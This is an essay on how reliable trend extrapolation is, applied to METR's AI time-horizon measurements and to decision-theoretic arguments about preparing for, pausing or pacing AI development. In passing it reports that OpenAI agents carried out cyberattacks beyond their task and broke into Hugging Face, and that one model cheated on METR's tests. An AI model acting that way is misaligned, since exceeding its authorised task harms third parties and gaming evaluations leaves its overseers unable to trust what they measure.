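Nuclear power and solar panels entered use in the 1950s. By 2013 the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had generally risen, by a factor of two or three. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Anyone who assumed in 1960 that new energy technologies become cheaper would have been right about solar panels but wrong about nuclear power.

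Some trends changed direction. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that coal-fired power stations became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. Solar power also became more expensive for a few years in the 2000s, but then its price resumed falling. During either rise, a forecaster would have seen a long decline that had recently reversed. She could not have known from the costs alone which reversal would last.

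Growth in production may be a less reliable trend than falling costs. As an illustration, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and in late 2026 the share is indeed still far below 20 percent. They contrasted their figure with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels generate 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, and suggested that the agency was being too cautious. The agency may have been too cautious even though their extrapolation was too high.

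The rate of improvement can also rise. Farmer and Lafond note that over very long periods computing has improved faster than exponentially, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have warned that forecasters who rely only on historical data tend to expect gradual innovation and risk missing rapid or nonlinear change.

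Projecting a trend correctly does not guarantee a correct forecast of what people will do with the technology. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, by the writer Dan Luu, scores well-known futurists and gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 percent. Kaku relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology, but in Luu's view he also treated such fields as a cure for everything. A forecaster cannot infer from a falling price per transistor when a particular product will work or whether people will buy it. The same problem arises when someone infers from a 16-hour time horizon which jobs AI will take over.

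Farmer and Lafond acknowledged that some of their series contain breaks, but argued that these are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. They left the breaks in, so the measured errors include their effects. Whether the results give a fair estimate of how often trends break depends on which series they started with.

### Which trends people plot

People usually chart a trend because it has already persisted, so its past regularity is weaker evidence that it will continue than it seems.

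Suppose that 1,000 quantities each have an even chance of doubling in any half-year. After three half-years, about 125 of them will have doubled every time. People will chart these, and each will seem to follow a law of growth, but about half will fail to double in the next half-year. The three doublings that made people notice a series cannot show that it will continue, so that has to be tested on later readings.

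Hindcasting deals with part of this problem because it scores each forecast on data from after the forecast date. But selection can still bias the result if researchers choose their series by looking at the whole record. Suppose a quantity has a 50 percent chance of doubling in each of six half-years, so that all 64 sequences of doublings and failures are equally likely. A researcher who wants to study quantities that grow keeps only the seven sequences with at least five doublings. Four of the seven begin with three doublings in a row, and three of those four double again in the fourth half-year. Her hindcast therefore puts the trend's chance of continuing at 75 percent, although the true chance is 50 percent.

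Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this on the full series, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. If a technology became cheaper for ten years and then returned to its original cost, anyone who extrapolated the trend in the tenth year would have been badly wrong, but the technology could fail their test, and the sample would then exclude those forecast errors.

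They checked whether the results depended on a few technologies by removing a random half of the sample in each of 10,000 trials. The growth of errors with the forecast horizon kept the same shape, so no handful of series produced the result. The test can't detect a bias that all 53 technologies share. The sample is also less varied than one might expect from its size, because 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals.

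Nagy and colleagues used a safer procedure. They included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in the same kind of unit, whether or not the cost had fallen. But people seldom collect ten years of data on a product that nobody buys. Production rarely falls in their data, which suggests that most technologies that failed commercially are missing.

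Studies of published forecasts also leave some forecasts out. Mullins's team checked 1,055 forecasts, less than half of those they had extracted, and a forecast had to be specific enough to check. People who give dates and quantities may also be more careful than those who don't, so the results may overstate the accuracy of forecasters as a group.

A better safeguard is to include technologies whose growth has already ended, so that the test covers the slowdown in growth. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* tests exponential and S-shaped curves on wind and solar power, and also on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, which have largely finished spreading around the world.

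### Forecasts about AI

AI has a long history of forecasts that predicted progress too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. His failure is evidence against expert opinion more than against extrapolation, because he was not extending a measured trend. Fye and colleagues, however, found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why.

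METR's time horizons make it possible to test trend forecasts of AI, but over a much shorter period than the cost studies covered. People noticed the trend in the measurements METR first published in 2025, so only later measurements can test it.

Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released a preprint arguing that METR's apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to level off. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and claims that these models effectively debunked the preprint "in real time".

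That verdict was premature because the new model's time horizon had not yet been measured. METR later estimated that the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Projecting from Opus 4.5 to February with METR's three doubling times gives roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours, so the estimate was above even the fastest trend. But its 95 percent interval was wide enough to include all three projections and even no progress since Opus 4.5.

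This one reading was evidence against a plateau but did not rule one out. A plateau at the level of Opus 4.5 has become much harder to defend since GPT-5.6 Sol's result in June, even with cheating counted as failure, and METR's later tests with longer tasks. But the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both very uncertain, and they are not fully independent because METR used largely the same tasks for both.

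Even if the preprint's critics were right about its timing, they may not have been right about the shape of the curve, since the readings so far don't rule out a higher ceiling. Someone who predicts a plateau too early can raise the ceiling and predict it again, just as someone who projects a doubling can change the starting year. Either forecast has a useful record only if its author states the ceiling or the rate in advance and keeps to it.

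The same readings are mixed on the rate of growth. Opus 4.6 was above the fastest projection, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated its cheating, and Naam's figures for OpenAI's own research tasks pointed to slower growth. The evidence favours continued growth over an immediate halt, but does not yet show which doubling time was the best forecast.

Selection is also harder to control for here than in the cost studies. Farmer and Lafond could remove half of their series and see whether the result changed, but METR's chart is a single series. Comparing it with other tests of AI helps only a little, because most of them cover the same models. When AI systems approach full marks on a test, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, so the charts that stay in use are mostly those that haven't flattened yet.

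## From a best bet to a decision

A government that accepts a trend forecast still has to decide how much to spend because of it. Reichenbach advised people to try even when they cannot know whether they will succeed. The fisherman in *Probability and Induction* should cast his net in unexplored waters, since otherwise he is "certain of getting nothing".

The philosopher Marc Lange objected that this advice "presumes that there is no cost to trying", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The table shows what the man gains if a catch is worth 10.

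| | Fish | No fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cast the net, at no cost | 10 | 0 |
| Cast the net, at a cost of 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Stay ashore | 0 | 0 |

If casting is free, the fisherman can't lose by it. If it costs him 1 in fuel and torn nets, he does better to stay ashore when there are no fish. If a catch is worth 10 and the chance of fish is *p*, casting gains him 10*p* − 1 on average, so he should cast only if *p* is above 0.1. He can't use Reichenbach's argument to find out whether *p* is that high, because Reichenbach designed the argument for people who don't know their chance of success.

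### Making no forecast

For a forecaster, staying ashore means making no forecast. Briesen thought this was the better way to avoid errors if nature is irregular. He also explained that errors have to count because someone who wanted only to have as many true beliefs as possible should believe everything, and would then believe every falsehood as well as every truth.

Suppose a correct forecast scores 1, a wrong one scores −2 and making no forecast scores 0. Making the forecast then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above 2/3. So when making no forecast is an option, the forecaster needs a probability to decide whether to make one.

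The usual reply is that people have to act. Reichenbach wrote that a passive man might sit and wait for what happens, but a man who wants to secure his food and dwelling is "obliged to be a gambler". A government that passes no law on AI because it refuses to forecast is still exposed to what AI does. If capabilities keep doubling, it will be as unprepared as one that confidently predicted a plateau.

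That is true, but it doesn't show that the government must adopt a forecast. It might do nothing because it expects a plateau, because precautions would cost too much even if the doubling continued, or because it expects to know more next year. If its advisers report that they don't know how long the trend will last, ministers must still choose a policy. They can sometimes do so without choosing a forecast, using rules that decision theorists have worked out.

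### Choosing without probabilities

Shaffer used two such rules to make Reichenbach's argument more exact. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the world is like, and better in at least one case. The maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Neither rule requires probabilities.

Shaffer's table compares using induction with not using it. A world counts as regular here if it is uniform enough for inductive rules to do better than chance.

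| | The world is regular | The world is not regular |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Assured success in the long run | No success |
| Do not use it | Possible success | No success |

Assured success is better than possible success, which is better than none. Using induction therefore dominates, since it is better in the left column and equal in the right. Under maximin the two options tie, because the worst outcome of each is "no success". Shaffer breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, which also favors induction.

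The table leaves out Lange's point because it doesn't include any loss from trying. If using induction in an irregular world involves any loss, however small, the top right entry becomes slightly worse than the one below it. Induction then no longer dominates. The maximin recommendation also reverses, because the worst outcome of using induction is now worse than the worst outcome of not using it. Under maximin, the fisherman should likewise stay ashore if casting involves any loss.

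For induction as a whole, Shaffer can reply that there is little to lose. *Going For Broke* (2010) compares Reichenbach's argument with desperate moves in sport and cards. A hockey team that is losing by one goal near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the team more likely to score, and even more likely to let in another goal, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Likewise, a bridge player who can make her contract only if one particular opponent holds a missing king may play as if that opponent has it, although the bidding suggests otherwise. She doesn't have to believe the king is there. But in bridge it matters how badly she fails, so this may be a poor choice even when it is her only way to win.

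*Going For Broke* holds that there are no such degrees of defeat for induction, because if nature is irregular, every method fails and there is nothing more to lose. That may be a fair defence of induction in general, but it doesn't carry over to a government or a firm, which can lose a little or a great deal by acting on a particular forecast.

### The same trend and opposite decisions

Suppose that a precaution against rapid AI progress costs a government 10, that being unprepared costs 100 if the trend holds, and that the precaution averts this whole loss. The table shows costs, so lower is better.

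| | Trend holds | Trend stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 |

Neither option dominates, because preparing is better if the trend holds and worse if it stops. Under maximin the government should prepare, since preparing limits its loss to 10. If it wants the lowest expected cost, it needs the probability *p* that the trend will hold. Preparing costs 10 either way and not preparing costs 100*p* on average, so it should prepare if *p* is above 0.1.

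Maximin is attractive here because the government can apply it without a forecast. But the government would make the same choice under maximin even if *p* were one in a million, when the expected loss from being unprepared would be only 0.0001.

It can also favour doing nothing. Suppose a firm is considering a data centre that will pay for itself only if the trend holds. If the firm builds and the trend stops, it loses 100. If it doesn't build and the trend holds, it misses a profit of 10.

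| | Trend holds | Trend stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 100 |
| Do not build | 10 | 0 |

Under maximin, the firm should not build. If it minimizes expected cost, it should build only when 100(1 − *p*) is less than 10*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 0.91. At *p* = 0.5, the government should prepare for the trend and the firm should not bet on it, though both are reasoning correctly from the same forecast.

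In real policy disputes, each side can usually name a worst case. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress because of the dangers. He also wrote there that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slower AI progress delays cures, slowing down has a terrible worst case too. Anyone who applies maximin has to compare these disasters, and can change the verdict by leaving one out. The rule takes no account of how likely either disaster is, though most people would want to know.

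### The size of the stake

Reichenbach didn't use maximin for practical decisions. He considered whether to go to the station to meet a friend who may not be on the train. He thought we should go if the chance that the friend is coming is one in three, even though the trip will probably be wasted, and stay at home if it is one in a hundred. These verdicts are consistent if leaving the friend stranded is more than 2 and less than 99 times as bad as a wasted trip.

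If the probability that the friend is coming is one in three, the best posit is that the friend isn't coming, because that is the more probable outcome, but the best action is to go. Reichenbach noted that by "best posit" he meant best only as a prediction, regardless of how much the outcome matters. He also held that a wager's value to a gambler depends on the possible winnings multiplied by the probability of success.

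A blind posit comes with no such probability. Reichenbach's argument may give the forecaster a reason to work with 16 hours rather than some other figure, though many rules share the guarantee. But it can't help her decide how much to stake on that figure. If she treats the posit as true, as he said people do with posits, she is in effect setting *p* at 1.

This matters more when precautions come in different sizes. Suppose a partial precaution costs 10 and averts half the loss of 100, while a full one costs 40 and averts all of it. The next table shows the expected cost of each policy under three convergent rules, using the chance each rule gave of four more doublings after three in a row.

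| Rule | Chance that the trend holds | No precaution | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 1.00 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.50 | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Five imaginary failures | 0.05 | 5 | 12.5 | 40 |

Followers of the straight rule should buy the full precaution, followers of Laplace's rule should buy the partial one, and sceptics should buy neither. All three rules have Reichenbach's guarantee, so his vindication supports all three policies equally.

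An appraised posit can settle the decision if there is evidence to support one, and its weight needn't be exact. In an earlier invented example, doubts about whether precedents apply to AI left the weight of the forecast somewhere between 0.14 and 0.44. The full precaution is better than the partial one only if *p* is above 0.6, so the government can rule out the full precaution. The partial precaution is better than none if *p* is above 0.2, which lies inside the range, so the government would need better evidence to choose between those two. Someone with only a blind posit can't narrow the choice this way.

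Using expected cost also needs a defence, because a government may face a decision like this only once. Reichenbach justified acting on probabilities by arguing that people who do so have the most success in the long run. He answered the objection about unrepeated decisions by arguing that the few great decisions of a life belong to the same long series of actions as posting a letter or catching a tram, and that following the probabilities brings the most success over the whole series.

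This works less well if one loss can end the series. Suppose a gambler stakes all his money on a coin toss that triples it if he wins. He gains half his stake on average, but if he does this ten times in a row, the chance that he has any money left is 1 in 1,024. People who think advanced AI could do irreversible damage are therefore justified in giving that outcome more weight than its probability times the damage it would do in an ordinary year. They still need some idea of the probability, since otherwise they would have to guard against every ruinous possibility anyone can describe.

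### A case for keeping the option to pause

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, is one of the clearest attempts to argue from a trend to a policy. It puts the length of software tasks that Anthropic's systems could complete at about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It gives a doubling time of roughly four months and concludes that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

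The increase from 4 minutes to 90 minutes is about 4.5 doublings, and the increase from 90 minutes to 12 hours is 3. These three readings therefore show growth slowing in the second year, but METR's interval for the last one is so wide that they are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

Anthropic considered three futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgment, or because there aren't enough chips and electricity. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought the stall unlikely because every capability it could measure had followed the same curve, and wrote, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." Anthropic was applying the straight rule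 to growth, and it acknowledged that its exponentials might turn out to be S-curves.

But Anthropic's recommendations were modest compared with the forecast. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and promised research on how companies could verify that their rivals had stopped. It expected to slow down or pause too if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

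An option can be worth buying even if the trend will probably fail. Suppose that in the first example the government can pay 1 now to be able to wait, see whether the trend holds, and prepare at a cost of 10 if it does. This costs 1 + 10*p* on average. Doing nothing costs 100*p*, so the option is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 0.011, and better than preparing at once if *p* is below 0.9. Forecasters with widely different estimates of *p* could therefore agree to buy it, including many who expect a plateau.

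The option's weak point is its assumption that the evidence will arrive in time. If there is an even chance that it comes too late, the option's expected loss is 1 + 55*p*, and preparing at once is better when *p* is above 0.16. The trend matters most here. Anthropic noted that past arms-control regimes took decades to build and wrote that "We don't have that long." Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a similar point by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A government that hurries loses little if AI stalls, but one that waits for clear readings while AI keeps its present pace may find, as METR did, that its tests no longer give any.

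### A case for slowing down now

By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to do more than prepare for a slowdown. He wrote that they "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. One was that companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI, which could speed up progress. The other was that AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task and had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents like these could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

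The incident had already happened, so someone who expects AI to stop improving tomorrow could still want companies to prevent a repetition. Amodei needed the trend to argue that the next such incident might come soon and be much worse. With a four-month doubling time, six to twelve months is one and a half to three doublings, a much shorter extrapolation than the two-year forecast. But a longer time horizon on METR's tests doesn't translate directly into economic damage, so he also needed to estimate what more capable agents could do and how defenders could respond.

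Some of the steps he proposed depend on the trend more than others. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices. This would be useful at almost any pace of progress. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with governments later seeking an agreement that includes other countries. To set such a limit, somebody has to estimate how far away the danger is.

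Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose those capabilities are six doublings away and each doubling takes four months, so they arrive in two years. To gain one more year, companies must stretch the doubling time to six months, cutting the pace by a third. If the capabilities are only two doublings away, they arrive in eight months, and gaining the same year means cutting the pace by 60 percent. A forecaster who knows the doubling time but not how many doublings remain can't say how large the slowdown should be.

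In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei put a figure on Anthropic's own first step. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, who thought this absurdly little, supposed that AI, once it was improving itself, would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days, which is less than the current doubling time.

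Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thought an international agreement was probably necessary, and he wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei’s position has to be that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

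This dispute is mostly about how much of the loss a given precaution averts. In the first example, where the precaution averts the whole loss, the government should prepare if *p* is above 0.1. If the precaution averts only a fifth of the loss, *p* must be above 0.5, and if it averts less than a tenth, it isn't worth its cost of 10 even when the trend is certain to hold. So two people can agree about the curve and still disagree about a 14-day wait, because one thinks that short delays add almost no safety. Neither Reichenbach's argument nor the record of trend forecasts bears on that question.

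### Policies that need less of a forecast

Häggström also made an argument that hardly uses the trend. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He argued that slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The argument resembles maximin, and it works at any doubling time. But its conclusion depends on the driver knowing that the canyon is close. Most of us drive in fog without stopping, because we have good reason to think there is no cliff nearby. Someone who doubts that AI is near a comparable danger needs evidence that it is, and not knowing the exact distance isn't such evidence.

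The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments make society more resilient instead of relying entirely on one view of AI's future. Paying for faster repairs to software vulnerabilities is a good candidate for such a policy. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of one project, its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could fix them. Governments would have reason to fund these repairs even if AI never improved again.

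Dominance becomes useful again for policies like this. Suppose a repair programme costs 10, prevents losses of 15 if AI progress stops and prevents losses of 60 if it continues. The government gains 5 in one case and 50 in the other, so the programme is better than doing nothing whatever *p* is, and the government can fund it without first settling the argument about trends.

Such a programme may still be far too small if the trend holds. A government that adopts it and rejects everything more expensive has decided that reducing the remaining risk isn't worth the money, and that decision again depends on how likely the trend is to hold. A government has good reason to start with policies that are worthwhile whether or not the trend holds, but their existence doesn't justify ruling out further measures.

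### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AI progress can change the outcome, because AI companies and governments read such forecasts and may act on them. If a forecast of continued doubling frightened them into a pause, the doubling would stop and the forecast would be wrong, although it had the effect the forecaster hoped for.

She can avoid this by making the forecast conditional. The AI Futures Project, on whose site Lifland published his reply, makes its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. A pause doesn't refute such a forecast, because the condition wasn't met. But nobody can then score the forecast either, and a forecaster who was wrong might blame a slowdown. She should therefore state in advance what would count as a slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day waits, for example, could explain a delay of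 weeks but not a trend that stalled for two years.

Decision-makers need conditional forecasts anyway. A minister deciding whether to act has to compare what will probably happen in each case, so the *p* in her table has to be the chance that the trend will hold if the government does nothing. If she uses an overall forecast instead, she can make a serious mistake. She might reason that because everyone is worried about AI, governments will slow it down and hers doesn't need to act, but if every minister reasons this way, no government will slow it down.

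Whether a warning slows the trend depends on who responds to it. METR's trend follows the most capable systems, so if one company pauses and a rival keeps going, the trend may continue. Anthropic likewise said that a pause by a single company would mainly change who the front-runner is. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and answered that "whoever wins AI wins." China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

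A warning might even speed up progress. Anthropic observed that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, so a convincing forecast of powerful AI gives companies and governments a reason to race as well as a reason to stop. To predict what will happen, a forecaster therefore has to predict their reactions, and a trend line through METR's measurements contains little information about those.

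If a pause does happen, people will disagree about whether it was necessary. The physician in Reichenbach's example faces the same difficulty on a small scale. If he operates and the patient recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened without the operation, but he can learn about it from similar patients who were not operated on. If all the leading AI companies paused together, no comparable group would carry on, so nobody could tell from the flat stretch on the chart whether the doubling would have continued.
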